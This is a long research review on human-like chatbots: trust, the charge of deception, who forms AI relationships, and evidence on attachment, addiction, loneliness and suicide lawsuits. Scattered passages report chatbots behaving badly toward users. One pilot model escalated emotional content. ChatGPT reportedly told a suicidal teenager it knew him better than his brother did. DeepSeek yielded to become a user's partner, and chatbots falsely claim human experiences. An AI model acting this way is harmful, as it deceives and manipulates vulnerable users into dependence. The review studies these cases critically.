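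On a seven-point scale, the warmest versions scored 1.3 points higher for human-likeness than the coldest and 0.6 points higher for trust. Competence had no clear effect on human-likeness but raised trust by 2.3 points. Almost all of the gain in trust from warmth came between the lowest and middle levels. A cold manner seems to reduce trust, while warmth above the middle level adds little, which would explain why the friendlier versions of GPT-4o gained no trust. However, each participant tried nine versions in a row, which probably made the differences more noticeable than in ordinary use.

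The other half talked to versions that differed in empathy. The chatbot seemed more human when its replies expressed the same feelings as the user and when they showed an understanding of the user's state of mind, but only the second kind of reply made people trust it more.

Attachment may take longer to develop than any of these experiments allowed. Akbulut and colleagues asked 992 people to talk with a language model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Some used a model that had access to earlier sessions, some used one that had their answers to a questionnaire, and the rest used one without personal information. Feelings of closeness depended more on repeated conversation than on whether the model had any information about the user, an effect that a single-session study would have missed.

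The five-day study did not vary human-like cues, so it can't show whether a less human-like assistant would have led to less closeness. A 2025 trial by Hannah Kirk and colleagues did vary how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship, and Akbulut and colleagues report that this had some effect on attachment. In their own pilot with 119 people, the model sometimes escalated the emotional content of a conversation. The researchers changed its instructions to prevent this before the main study, a protection that users of commercial chatbots may not have.

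The evidence does not support the assumption that making a chatbot more human-like increases trust in short, casual text conversations. It leaves open the concern about attachment, which can grow over weeks of use without people coming to think the system is more reliable.

### The charge of deception

Critics also object to human-like design for reasons that do not depend on trust. *Chatbots Are Not People*, a report by the American consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, accuses companies of designing chatbots that pose as people and deceptively present themselves as having uniquely human qualities. One complaint here is that users may not know they are talking to a machine, which can be corrected with a notice, as some laws require. Another is that the machine appears to care about users, who may keep that impression after reading the notice.

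People who respond to this human-like appearance may not all have been deceived. PsyPost's *Deceptive AI interactions can feel more deep and genuine* reports on a study suggesting that people can bond with an artificial partner while knowing that it is not human. Weizenbaum's secretary also knew that ELIZA was a program. If these people believe nothing false, the objection to human-like design has to be that it exploits their social instincts, not that it is dishonest.

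The deception charge also assumes that the system has no inner life. Some statements would be false even if it had one. A language model did not grow up in Shanghai, and an ordinary chatbot that does no computing between messages can't have been lonely while its user was away. But "I'm sad to hear that" is false only if the system feels nothing like sadness.

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, thinks the question of whether AI is conscious is a distraction for now. In *Seemingly Conscious AI is Coming*, Suleyman (2025) argues that within two or three years developers could build a system that seems conscious, using techniques that exist or are close to maturity. It would have fluent language, an empathetic personality, a long memory and apparent desires, and it would set its own goals and make claims about its own experience. He sees no evidence that current models are conscious,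 but he expects many people to become convinced that such a system is and then campaign for its rights. He argues that this would divide society and draw attention away from the welfare of people and animals.

Suleyman thinks such a system would not appear by accident, so companies can choose not to build it. He wants assistants that never claim to suffer or to feel shame or jealousy, and that sometimes deliberately break the illusion of being a person. Companies can leave out claims of suffering without making an assistant less useful. But he recognises that memory and the ability to plan are also what make an assistant useful, so companies will build those anyway. His company sells an assistant, Copilot, which he wants to be a supportive companion, so he opposes only some human-like features.

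Others think the question of consciousness is open and should affect how developers behave now. Suleyman quotes academics who say people owe moral consideration to any being with a "non-negligible chance" of being conscious, and who expect some AI systems to qualify soon. He calls this premature and dangerous. But he also writes that nobody can observe another being's consciousness directly and that claims of AI suffering will be very hard to refute. This is hard to reconcile with his confidence about what assistants should say, because if a system did have feelings, training it to deny them would be deceptive.

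Whether an assistant is more likely to be wrong in claiming feelings or in denying them depends on how likely it is to have them. The typical AI researcher in the survey by Dreksler and colleagues thought subjective experience very unlikely in existing systems but a real possibility by 2034. If that is right, a chatbot that says it is sad today is almost certainly misleading its user, but in 2034 a flat denial of feelings would also be hard to justify. An assistant could avoid both mistakes by saying, when asked, that nobody knows for certain whether systems like it feel anything.

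Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, offers a third way to understand such statements. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds describe a chatbot as playing a character, so people can say that the character is sad or wants something without attributing sadness or desire to the program. Shanahan wrote in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) that this framing lets people use human terms "with a degree of impunity".

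Shanahan and his co-authors point out that the comparison with an actor is imperfect. An actor studies one part in advance, while a language model begins with a range of possible characters and narrows it as the conversation continues, more like a performer in improvised theatre. A model asked about its childhood might describe Shanghai, then Lisbon if the user regenerated the answer. Both answers would fit the preceding conversation without reporting a memory. This account also fits the finding by Ibrahim and colleagues that one human-like reply tends to lead to another.

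If human terms are this easy to misread, it might matter how companies and journalists describe AI. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) compared people's opinions before and after they read descriptions of AI systems, some written in human-like language. The wording made no meaningful difference, although most of the results for language models were inconclusive. Talking to a chatbot may well affect people's beliefs more than reading about one.

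On Shanahan's account, a chatbot that says "I'm sad" is playing a role, so it is neither lying nor reporting a feeling. Theatre audiences are not deceived, because they know they are watching a play. Whether a chatbot's user is in the same position depends on what the user asked for. Someone who asks a companion app to play a Victorian detective knows that the detective's childhood is invented, but someone who asks a general assistant for help with a landlord has not agreed to any fiction when the assistant says it remembers how stressful its own last move was.

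## Who forms relationships with AI systems, and how do those relationships begin?

Estimates of how many people use AI for comfort, friendship or romance range from about 3 percent to 71 percent, mainly because they measure different things. Some studies count conversations and others count people, and survey questions about chatbots in general include people who have only used one for a practical task, such as finding a recipe.

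### What the numbers count

According to reports from the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude, about 3 percent of interactions involve emotional support. In a nationally representative American survey, about 25 percent of users said they had turned to AI for it. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites both figures, which are compatible because the first counts interactions and the second counts users. For example, if 100 people each have 25 conversations with a chatbot in a month, and 25 of them ask for comfort in three conversations each, then 75 of the 2,500 conversations, or 3 percent, involve emotional support.

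Surveys also miss people who don't think of their chats as emotional. *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions* (2026) cites a study in which 92.9 percent of participants showed companionship-style behaviour in their conversation logs, but only 11.8 percent said they used AI for companionship. Some participants may have been embarrassed to admit it. The higher figure also depends on how companionship is defined, and a broad enough definition would include anyone who told a chatbot about a bad day.

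*The Arc of Artificial Romance* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) cites a survey of 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30. Among those who were dating, engaged or married, 15 percent regularly used a chatbot that simulated a romantic partner, and another 20 to 30 percent had at least tried one. These figures exclude single people, who might use such chatbots more or less often. In a survey of British and American adults, 71 percent reported some experience with AI companions or chatbots, including 79.5 percent of 18- to 24-year-olds. Using a narrower measure, Psychiatric Times (2026) reports that about 16 percent of adults use AI companions.

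Surveys of teenagers measure different things. Chen and Hiniker cite a 2025 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, in which about one in five high-school students said that they or someone they knew had had a romantic relationship with an AI system. The share of students who have had such a relationship themselves may be much smaller, because one well-known case could lead a whole class to say yes. The American Institute for Boys and Men (2025) cites a survey by Common Sense Media, a group that advises parents about media, in which just over half of American teenagers regularly used AI companions.

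Figueroa (2026), in *Teens are Relying on AI for Emotional Support. Policymakers Must Respond*, reports that nearly one in five young Americans, about 8 million people, ask chatbots for mental health advice. A teenager can ask for advice without feeling any bond with the chatbot. Figueroa, a doctor who interviews teenagers about AI, also notes that 64 percent of teenagers say they use chatbots but only 51 percent of parents think their child does, so surveys of parents probably underestimate use.

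Dedicated companion apps have far fewer users than general assistants. Singapore Management University reports that Replika claims more than 42 million users, which may include people who signed up once and left. Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters and imitations of celebrities, reportedly has 20 million users a month, more than half of them under 24. If 2 percent of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users treated it as a companion, they would outnumber Character.AI's monthly users.

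### Accidental and deliberate beginnings

Shi and colleagues argue that emotional support from AI typically begins by accident, while people are using general assistants for practical tasks. For example, a worker asks for help with a tense email and complains about the colleague who will receive it. The assistant fixes the email and responds with sympathy. The worker likes this, reveals more the next time and may eventually open the assistant just to talk. Shi and colleagues compare this to a friendship at work, where two people start with a shared task and later mention something personal. Personal matters are easier to raise with an assistant because it is available at midnight and people don't worry about boring or burdening it.

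Shi and colleagues think lawmakers have based rules on the common picture of a lonely person who deliberately seeks out a companion app, and may miss most of the people affected.

Direct evidence for accidental beginnings comes from an analysis of a Reddit community for people with AI companions, many of whom had not set out to find one. But members of such a community are already interested in AI companionship, so their stories can't show how often a request for help with an email leads to a relationship. Most people who make such requests may never get personal with the AI. Some members may also prefer to remember an accident, since many people look down on those who seek an AI partner.

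Shi and colleagues also describe an experiment in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day over 28 days. Those assigned to discuss personal matters became more inclined to take such matters to an AI. Because the researchers assigned the topics, this result concerns what follows emotional conversations, not how they start. Preferences also shifted in another group that could talk about anything, as people ordinarily can. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* adds that students may treat a responsive chatbot as a confidant even when they receive it as a support tool.

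The evidence that loneliness leads people to AI companions is mostly correlational. *Pathways of long-term AI virtual companion app use on users' attachment emotions* cites research in which people who had friend-like conversations with AI companions were lonelier than non-users. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* describes a meta-analysis of 21 papers that found an association between loneliness and chatbot use in both directions. Lonely people may turn to chatbots, and heavy use may make people lonelier.

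Shi and colleagues accept that lonely people are over-represented among those who get emotional support from AI. This is compatible with their argument about accidental beginnings, because lonely people can also start by accident. A student with no friends at a new university might ask ChatGPT about an essay and end up telling it about being lonely. The evidence makes it plausible that accidental beginnings are common, but not that they outnumber deliberate ones. To find out, researchers would have to follow a large group of new users from their first conversation.

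### How a romance with an AI system develops

In the spring and summer of 2026, Chen and Hiniker of the University of Washington interviewed 16 people who had begun a romantic relationship with an AI system between the ages of 18 and 25. Ten used companion or role-play products such as Replika and Character.AI, and six used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. Twelve also shared annotated screenshots of important moments, and another shared a full chat log.

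Many of them fit the picture of the lonely seeker. They described having nobody to talk to, family conflict, rejection or exam stress. Others went looking for a companion, but not necessarily because they were lonely. Some wanted to try out a fantasy, such as a relationship with a celebrity or a professor, and at least two were curious after seeing someone use Character.AI in an online video.

One woman told DeepSeek that she loved it. It gently turned her down and said she should love someone in the real world. She kept telling it how she felt for three or four days, until it agreed to be her partner. Singh and colleagues simulated this kind of persistence in their tests.

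The relationships deepened because the companion was always available and participants had to give little in return. Several were relieved that they no longer had to burden their friends. One woman went from talking to her companion for about two hours a day to talking from waking until she fell asleep. Another told her companion she was pregnant, and they acted out check-ups and shopped for imaginary baby clothes. Many participants were ashamed, and one man hid the relationship from friends who opposed AI.

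Thirteen of the 16 participants had conflicts with their companions. Seven broke up with them, and five of the seven later went back. Lost memories and software updates caused many of the problems, because a companion that had forgotten a family quarrel or changed its manner no longer seemed like the same partner. One woman permanently lost access to a long conversation. Other participants left because they no longer needed the companion. One man lost interest once his exams were over. Another participant wanted a partner who could watch a film with her instead of searching the web for things to say about it.

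Those who went back mostly did so because they were lonely, in one case after about a year. Others stayed in touch on different terms. One woman who had hoped the relationship would last forever now describes her companion as free therapy and is trying to stop using it. Four of the 16 had wondered whether they might meet their companion outside the chat or firmly believed they might, in some cases after death.

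Chen and Hiniker recruited through Reddit, the Chinese platform RedNote, Discord communities devoted to companion apps, and direct messages to people who had written publicly about their relationships. Someone who tried a companion for a week and got bored was unlikely to volunteer, so the study can't show how often these relationships form or end in a breakup. Participants also relied on memory and chose which screenshots to share.

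The resemblance to human romance that Chen and Hiniker report may also come partly from their interview questions. They asked how each relationship began, developed and ended, and whether the participant had ever had an argument or break-up with the companion. People who answer such questions in order will tend to describe something like a human romance.

### Attachment or addiction?

One participant compared her relationship to taking drugs. Researchers disagree about whether to take such comparisons literally. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, argue that chatbot addiction is real. The team, mostly at the University of British Columbia, collected posts and comments from 14 Reddit forums and analysed 334 in which people described their own addictive use.

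They compared these accounts with the psychologist Mark Griffiths's six components of behavioural addiction. The activity dominates a person's thoughts, conflicts with the rest of life and changes their mood. The person feels bad without it, relapses when trying to cut down and needs more of it to get the same effect (tolerance).

Of the 334 entries, 197 mentioned at least one symptom. Chatbots dominated the person's thoughts (preoccupation) in 109 entries, about a third of the total, and interfered with daily life in 63. People had tried and failed to cut down in 45, and felt distress without the chatbot (withdrawal) in 38, about one in nine. These shares seem low for people who called themselves addicted, but a short post may not list every symptom.

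Shen and colleagues did not find tolerance in the usual sense of needing increasing amounts of time. They suggest that people who develop tolerance to chatbots instead open more conversations and use them for a wider range of purposes. But people also do this with any tool they find useful, so this definition would make it hard to distinguish addiction from satisfied use. Neuroscience News' *Teens Struggle to Break Up with Their AI Chatbots* reports on a Drexel University study of 318 posts by teenagers that did find escalating use, along with the other five components of addiction.

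Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, question whether "ChatGPT addiction" is a useful idea. Shen and colleagues summarise their main objection as a lack of evidence that people suffer harm or have trouble functioning. The Reddit accounts partly answer this, since people described neglecting their schoolwork, and having chest pain when they did anything other than chat. But the accounts can't show that the chatbot was the cause, because depression might lead someone both to neglect schoolwork and to talk to a chatbot. UBC News acknowledges in the university's own announcement, *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?*, that AI addiction is not yet a clinical diagnosis.

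Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure dependence. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, found that many studies start from the concept of addiction and adapt criteria developed for gaming or social media use. The review of mental health harms warns that such questionnaires may confuse emotional dependence with practical reliance. A programmer who gets anxious when an assistant is offline could score much like someone who misses an AI companion.

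In psychology, attachment is a bond with a particular person whom someone seeks out for comfort and misses when they are apart. Researchers have begun to measure something similar with AI. The editorial *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* describes a 15-item scale, developed with 1,259 participants, that covers closeness to AI, use of AI in place of human contact, and moral regard for AI. It also proposes, as a hypothesis rather than an established syndrome, that a bond becomes a problem when a person repeatedly can't adapt to changes in one particular AI relationship.

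The evidence is thin. Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, reviewed 22 empirical studies of engagement with conversational AI and rated 16 as weaker evidence and six as moderate. Yan worked alone and did not keep a full record of the searches, so another reviewer might have chosen or rated the studies differently.

Attachment and addiction lead to different predictions about what happens when a chatbot disappears. Someone addicted to chatting should be content with an equally good chatbot, while someone attached to a companion should miss that particular one. The woman who lost her conversation with DeepSeek seems attached in this sense, as does a participant who wondered after each update whether her companion was still himself. Many of the Reddit users seem different. Shen and colleagues classed 125 cases as escapist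 role-play, in which people immerse themselves in invented stories, sometimes with several versions of the same character at once. Only 86 were mainly about an emotional bond, and 13 involved compulsive question-asking.

What helped people stop also differed. Substitutes such as writing, drawing and gaming helped in 18 of 19 accounts of role-play. Making human friends helped all four people with an emotional bond who reported trying it, but none of the three role-players. These numbers are very small, and the people who wrote about quitting may not be typical, but the differences suggest that neither label suits everyone.

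Emotional dependence is an attachment to an assistant that makes the assistant hard to give up and can weaken the user's free, informed choice. A user can be dependent without being diagnosed with addiction. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants, who skipped classes and stopped studying so that she could talk to her companion, was probably dependent in this sense. The man who lost interest after his exams probably was not, although he had also felt that he needed his companion.

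## Do relationships with AI systems leave people better or worse off?

The student who skipped classes to talk to her companion was obviously harmed, but most people who confide in an AI system do nothing so drastic. Researchers studying the effects on them have reached conflicting conclusions. Some report that AI companions relieve loneliness, and others that the heaviest users of chatbots are the loneliest. Both findings may be right, because the researchers studied different people over different periods and measured different things.

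### Why the results conflict

Much of the conflict between findings comes from self-selection, the bias that arises when people who choose to use a product already differ from those who don't. Suppose a town has 1,000 adults, 200 of them lonely, and 40 percent of the lonely people and 10 percent of the others start using an AI companion. That makes 80 lonely users and 80 who aren't lonely, so half of users are lonely, compared with 14 percent of non-users (120 of 840). A survey would show that users are more than three times as likely to be lonely, even if the companion had no effect on anyone.

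The companion could even help and still look harmful. If it ended the loneliness of 20 of the 80 lonely users, 60 of the 160 users, or 37.5 percent, would still be lonely, far above the rate among non-users.

Random assignment removes self-selection bias. If a researcher tosses a coin to decide who gets a companion, lonely people end up in both groups in roughly equal numbers. But while researchers can ask people to chat for five minutes a day, they can't make them fall in love or talk until they fall asleep. Results about heavy use therefore usually come from comparing participants who chose to chat more with those who chose to chat less, which brings self-selection back into the trial.

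The findings also depend on what researchers compare chatbot use with. Some trials compare it with doing nothing, and *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a three-week trial that compared it with playing word games. Trials that compare one chatbot with another can show which design is better for people, but not whether people would be better off using neither.

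Loneliness can mean a momentary feeling or one that has lasted for months. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) cites research in which AI companions relieved momentary loneliness by making people feel heard. It also cites research in which heavy, dependent use displaced human contact and made loneliness worse, particularly for people who already had little support. A person can also do better on one measure and worse on another. Fabes and colleagues describe a 2026 survey in which people who were more attached to their chatbot reported greater well-being but had a less clear sense of who they were.

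### Relief over an hour or a week

The best-known evidence that companions help is *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, a Harvard Business School working paper by De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024). Earlier researchers had mostly interviewed or surveyed people who already used companion apps. In one survey, students who used Replika were lonelier than the average student but felt that the app gave them a lot of support. De Freitas and colleagues considered self-selection by far the biggest problem with such evidence, so they ran experiments.

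In one experiment, participants rated their loneliness before and after a single session in which they either talked to an AI companion, interacted with another person, watched YouTube videos or did nothing. The companion reduced loneliness about as much as the other person did, and more than the videos. In a separate experiment, the companion reduced loneliness consistently over seven days.

To test why this happened, the researchers also compared an empathetic companion with an assistant that showed no empathy and with a simple chatbot that could do only a few tasks. The quality of the conversation explained part of the relief, but feeling heard explained more.

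People who rate their loneliness twice may guess what the researchers hope to find and adjust their second answer. To address this, De Freitas and colleagues repeated the experiment with a rating only at the end, and the AI companion still reduced loneliness. Participants also underestimated how much the companion would help, so it is less likely that they just reported what they had expected to feel.

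*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) points out that the human comparison in the single-session experiment was a stranger. A stranger is easier to match than an old friend. The same review describes a study in which people texted every day with either a chatbot or a randomly assigned human peer, and texting with the human reduced loneliness more. That comparison somewhat favored the human peers, because the pairs had met briefly in person beforehand and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations.

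The review also reports a six-week study in which college students given a wellness companion app ended up with better emotional and general well-being than students who were not given it. The result may not apply to apps that play a romantic partner, which are quite different from one that coaches students towards healthier habits.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the 28-day ChatGPT experiment that Shi and colleagues drew on. Researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI randomly assigned each American participant to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their choice. Everyone who finished received $100.

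On average, participants became very slightly less lonely and socialised very slightly less. Because every participant used a chatbot, it is unclear whether chatbots caused either change. The researchers acknowledge that holidays or the time of year could have caused both.

The differences between the assigned groups were tiny too. People who discussed personal topics ended up 0.03 points lonelier on a four-point scale than people who chose their own topics. That is about a twenty-fifth of the standard deviation of participants' initial loneliness scores, which was 0.77. People who used the expressive voice ended up 0.03 points less lonely than those who used text, and 0.11 points less emotionally dependent on a five-point scale.

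The statistical method makes even these small differences uncertain. The researchers compared people who had spent similar amounts of time chatting, but the expressive voice had itself led people to chat longer (6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text). Adjusting for a consequence of the assignment can undo some of the benefit of random assignment. Only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled remained in the final sample. If people who disliked the chatbot or found it upsetting were more likely to leave, the results would be too favourable.

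The result that worries people most is that participants who used ChatGPT for longer each day tended to fare worse. For each standard deviation of extra daily use, they were 0.03 points lonelier at the end, socialised 0.05 points less on a six-point scale and scored 0.10 points higher on emotional dependence. These figures are adjusted for each person's score at the start of the study, or after the first week for dependence. But the study did not assign the extra time, so it may not have caused these differences. For example, a participant whose relationship ended in the second week might well have felt lonelier, seen fewer friends and talked to ChatGPT for longer.

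Even the heavy users in this trial spent little time with the chatbot. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the most active averaged under 28 minutes, whereas one of Chen and Hiniker's participants talked to her companion all day. Most participants were also far from dependent. They rated statements such as that they could not bear to lose the chatbot, and after the first week the average answer was 1.45, where 1 means "disagree".

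Shi and colleagues reported a shift towards confiding in AI, based on a question in this trial about whether people would prefer to talk to a human or an AI about personal issues. Among those assigned personal topics, preference for a human fell by 10.3 percent over the 28 days and preference for an AI rose by 11.6 percent. The corresponding changes were 5.4 and 9.5 percent among those who chose their own topics, and preferences barely changed among those who discussed non-personal topics.

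Shi and colleagues do not say whether these are relative changes or percentage points. For example, if preference for humans started at 70 on a 100-point scale, a 10.3-point fall would leave it at about 60, and a 10.3 percent fall would leave it at about 63. Either fall is large compared with the other effects in the trial.

The personal-topics group also scored 0.06 points lower on emotional dependence than the group with free choice. People can evidently become more willing to confide in an AI system without feeling that they need it. Someone who tells ChatGPT about a quarrel as well as telling a friend may be no worse off, but someone who stops telling the friend may weaken the friendship. The question measured what people said they would prefer, so it can't show how many of them confided less in friends.

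### Chatbots designed to seek a relationship

Researchers varied the voice and the topic in the trial with ChatGPT. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) instead varied how strongly a chatbot tried to form a bond, in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. Most of the team worked at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems.

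A language model represents text as long lists of numbers. The researchers found a pattern in those numbers associated with friendly, self-revealing replies. Adding the pattern made the model warmer, and subtracting it made the model colder and more formal. They applied it at five strengths to Llama 3.1, whose inner workings are open to researchers. Participants could not easily talk the model out of its manner, which they might have done if the researchers had only given it written instructions.

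In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of the five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned the version, whether people discussed emotional topics or British politics, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered the questionnaires again a month later.

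In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Attachment did not fade in the same way. Participants who used the warm versions reported feeling sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on average, and were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. The effects were strongest for a moderately warm version, and the warmest version put some people off.

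Kirk and colleagues classified 23 percent of participants as showing signs of dependency because those participants became sadder about conversations ending while liking the model less. They describe this as a split between wanting something and liking it, which is also a feature of addiction. They estimate that one more person will show this pattern for every 23 who use a warm version of the model instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if the conversations are also emotional.

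"Dependency" is too strong a word for what the researchers measured. They classified people by the direction their ratings moved, so someone whose sadness rose from very low to fairly low could count as dependent. Sadness also rose mainly in the last week, when people knew the daily chats were about to end, and people can be sorry to finish something without depending on it.

Participants' actions suggest some real attachment. At the end, 44 percent chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the model. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single conversation, though the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two trials.

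The researchers also measured depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general well-being with standard questionnaires, and combined the answers into scores for emotional and social health. After four weeks, the estimated difference in emotional health between people who had used warm versions and people who had used cold ones was 0.00 standard deviations, with a margin of 0.05 either way. For social health, the difference was 0.04 in favour of the warm versions, which chance could easily explain.

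This fits the short-term experiments better than it may seem to. People felt slightly better right after talking to a warm chatbot, but the benefit shrank over the four weeks. And both groups talked to an AI system, so if any friendly listener relieves loneliness to some extent, comparing the two groups would not show it.

Topic mattered slightly more than warmth. Participants who talked about their emotions finished with slightly worse emotional health than those who talked about politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with people who had only one conversation, the emotional group did no better or worse, while the politics group improved. Kirk and colleagues therefore think emotional conversations may use up time that people could spend on something more beneficial. But it is not obvious why discussing government policy for a month should improve anyone's mood, and this comparison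 was not random either.

### A year on Character.AI

Four weeks is short compared with a friendship, and some users have kept the same AI companion for years. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 American adults who used Character.AI and surveyed them again about a year later, when 439 responded. The surveys measured how intensively people used the chatbots, how much they used them for companionship and how much personal information they revealed.

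People who used chatbots intensively at the first survey tended to still do so a year later, and they also came to use them more for companionship. Heavier use at the second survey was associated with less time spent with other people in person, which was associated with lower well-being. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as displacement, in which chatbot use takes up time people would otherwise spend with friends and family.

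Heavier use is only weakly linked to lower well-being through reduced time with other people. People one standard deviation above average in intensity of use spent about 0.17 standard deviations less time with others, and each additional standard deviation of time with others was associated with about 0.14 standard deviations higher well-being. Multiplying the two gives a difference in well-being of about 0.02 standard deviations.

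The direction of causation is also uncertain. The researchers asked about time with other people only in the second survey, alongside current chatbot use and well-being. Someone who had moved to a new city that spring might have had fewer people to see, felt low and chatted more with a favourite character. The statistics would look the same if chatbot use had led that person to see less of their friends. Chatbot use in the first survey had no direct link to well-being a year later.

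The survey had no comparison group of non-users, and 63 percent of participants dropped out, mostly because they had left the website where they were recruited. Those who returned had lower well-being at the start than those who didn't, and had used Character.AI less intensively. Zhang and colleagues corrected for the differences they had measured but acknowledge that they could not correct for others. The survey is still valuable because few other studies have followed companion users for so long. It shows that displacement is plausible and probably small on average, though it could be large for a few people.

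*Disrupted Companionship* (2026) summarises a study of social media posts by Yuan and colleagues that points in a similar direction. The study was a quasi-experiment, a method that imitates a trial without assigning anyone to a group. The researchers found that AI companion users increasingly expressed several kinds of distress online. In interviews, users also said they felt validated and had a chance to practise social situations. Posts can reveal changes that questionnaires miss, but people may start using a companion because their lives are getting worse, and a quasi-experiment can't fully rule that out.

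### When does reliance become harmful?

Average scores reveal little about what a harmful relationship looks like. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the conversations themselves in *From Reliance to Overreliance*. They define emotional reliance as turning to an AI system for emotional support, which they don't regard as a problem. It becomes over-reliance when it is increasingly intense, compulsive or exclusive, or when it reduces the user's autonomy, as when someone leaves important decisions to the chatbot. They classify harm separately, since a person can over-rely on a chatbot without visible harm, or be harmed without over-relying on it. Harm might be distress, damage to a particular relationship or withdrawal from other people.

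Five annotators applied these categories to 114 conversation histories that 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika had donated. They had already removed histories that consisted only of role-play, because a character's despair is weak evidence of the user's. They found at least one sign of over-reliance in 63 percent of the histories and visible harm in 12 of them (10.5 percent).

The 63 percent includes every history with at least one message containing such a sign, so long histories, some with thousands of messages, had many more chances to qualify. Only 9.8 percent of users' messages contained one. Of the 303 people originally surveyed, 167 agreed to share their chats, and those with the most troubling ones may have refused. Harm that users never mentioned to the chatbot would also be missing from the histories.

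Signs of over-reliance often appeared alongside harm, but no single behaviour reliably indicated harm. Much depended on whether the person was also in distress, deferred to the chatbot's judgement or had few others to turn to. For example, a widower who says good night to his chatbot every evening and has lunch with his daughter on Sundays is in a different position from someone who says good night to a chatbot and speaks to nobody else.

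### Deaths and lawsuits

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother alleges that her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, became deeply attached to a Character.AI persona, withdrew from other activities and saw the chatbot as a romantic partner before he died by suicide. The family of 16-year-old Adam Raine told a United States Senate hearing that he died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Shi and colleagues cite messages from that testimony in which the chatbot claimed to know him better than his brother did.

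Cases like these can provide evidence that controlled trials can't, such as chat records showing what a system wrote to a teenager in distress, whether it encouraged him to talk to someone, and how its replies changed over months. Lindahl (2026) reports in *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* that a team at Carnegie Mellon University is studying court documents because private conversations are otherwise hard to obtain.

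Lawsuits are much weaker evidence about cause. A complaint gives one side's account, supported by messages its lawyers selected. Even with a complete record, we can't know what would have happened to the same boy without the chatbot. A court may conclude that a product probably contributed to one death, but this would not tell us how often such deaths occur or whether chatbots raise or lower the total number of suicides. More than a billion people use chatbots, so some users would die by suicide in any given week even if chatbots had no effect.

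The same caution applies to reports of benefits. Some Replika users credit the app with easing their suicidal thoughts, but they can't know what would have happened without it.

Trials can't rule out rare harms. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 100,000, a trial with 2,000 participants would most likely include nobody it affected. Kirk and colleagues also monitored their participants' welfare throughout, which made the study safer than ordinary use. A trial can therefore find no average effect on well-being even if chatbots are disastrous for a few people.

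### How far the findings reach

The best-supported finding is that talking to an AI companion makes many adults feel less lonely for a while. Several randomized experiments support this for a single session, and one supports it over a week. The evidence for benefit beyond that is thin.

Chatting with an AI system for a few minutes a day over four weeks seems unlikely to make ordinary adults' well-being much better or worse. Two large trials found only small differences between groups, though neither included a group that did not use AI. Over the same period, a warm chatbot increases attachment, and personal conversations probably make people more willing to confide in an AI system. Nobody has shown whether these changes last after a trial ends or lead to fewer friendships.

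Studies have repeatedly linked heavy use to loneliness, but so far their participants have chosen how much to chat, so the studies can't show which causes the other. One way to test this would be to ask a random half of heavy users to cut back for several months and see whether they spend more time with other people. This would be a better test than giving chatbots to people who never wanted one. In the ChatGPT trial, about 70 percent of participants had never used a companion app.

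The largest gap in the evidence concerns teenagers, who are the focus of the lawsuits. The two four-week trials, the Character.AI survey and the study of donated conversations included only adults, so they provide almost no direct evidence about lonely 14-year-olds. Researchers have good ethical reasons not to assign vulnerable teenagers to a chatbot that encourages them to form a relationship with it, so evidence about them will probably continue to come from surveys, company records and court cases.

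## What would make a relationship with an AI assistant acceptable?

To judge which relationships with AI systems are acceptable, we need an account of how an assistant and the company behind it ought to treat a person. Better evidence about loneliness would not settle the question, because a chatbot could cheer someone up by lying to them, or treat them well without making them any happier. *The Code That Binds Us* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024), which reworks a chapter of the DeepMind report, proposes such an account.

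They call a relationship appropriate if it is not inappropriate, so they look for requirements that no relationship should violate and leave users to decide what kind of relationship, if any, they want beyond that. They set this modest aim because people reasonably disagree about what a good relationship with an assistant would be. Someone who wants a brisk secretary and someone who wants a confidant can still agree that neither assistant should threaten them.

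The requirements apply to every conversational assistant, including those not built for companionship. A teenager learning to code with an AI tutor might start telling it about trouble at home, giving the tutor a second role its developer never planned.

### Four values

Manzini and colleagues began by asking what makes relationships between people appropriate. They drew on medical ethics, virtue ethics (which concerns good character) and care ethics (which starts from the fact that people depend on one another).

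They first ask whether a relationship brings some benefit. A friend who offers you a bed when you have lost your home benefits you, and a close friendship is also worth having for its own sake. A relationship need not always help, but there is a presumption against one that never helps or whose burdens consistently outweigh its benefits.

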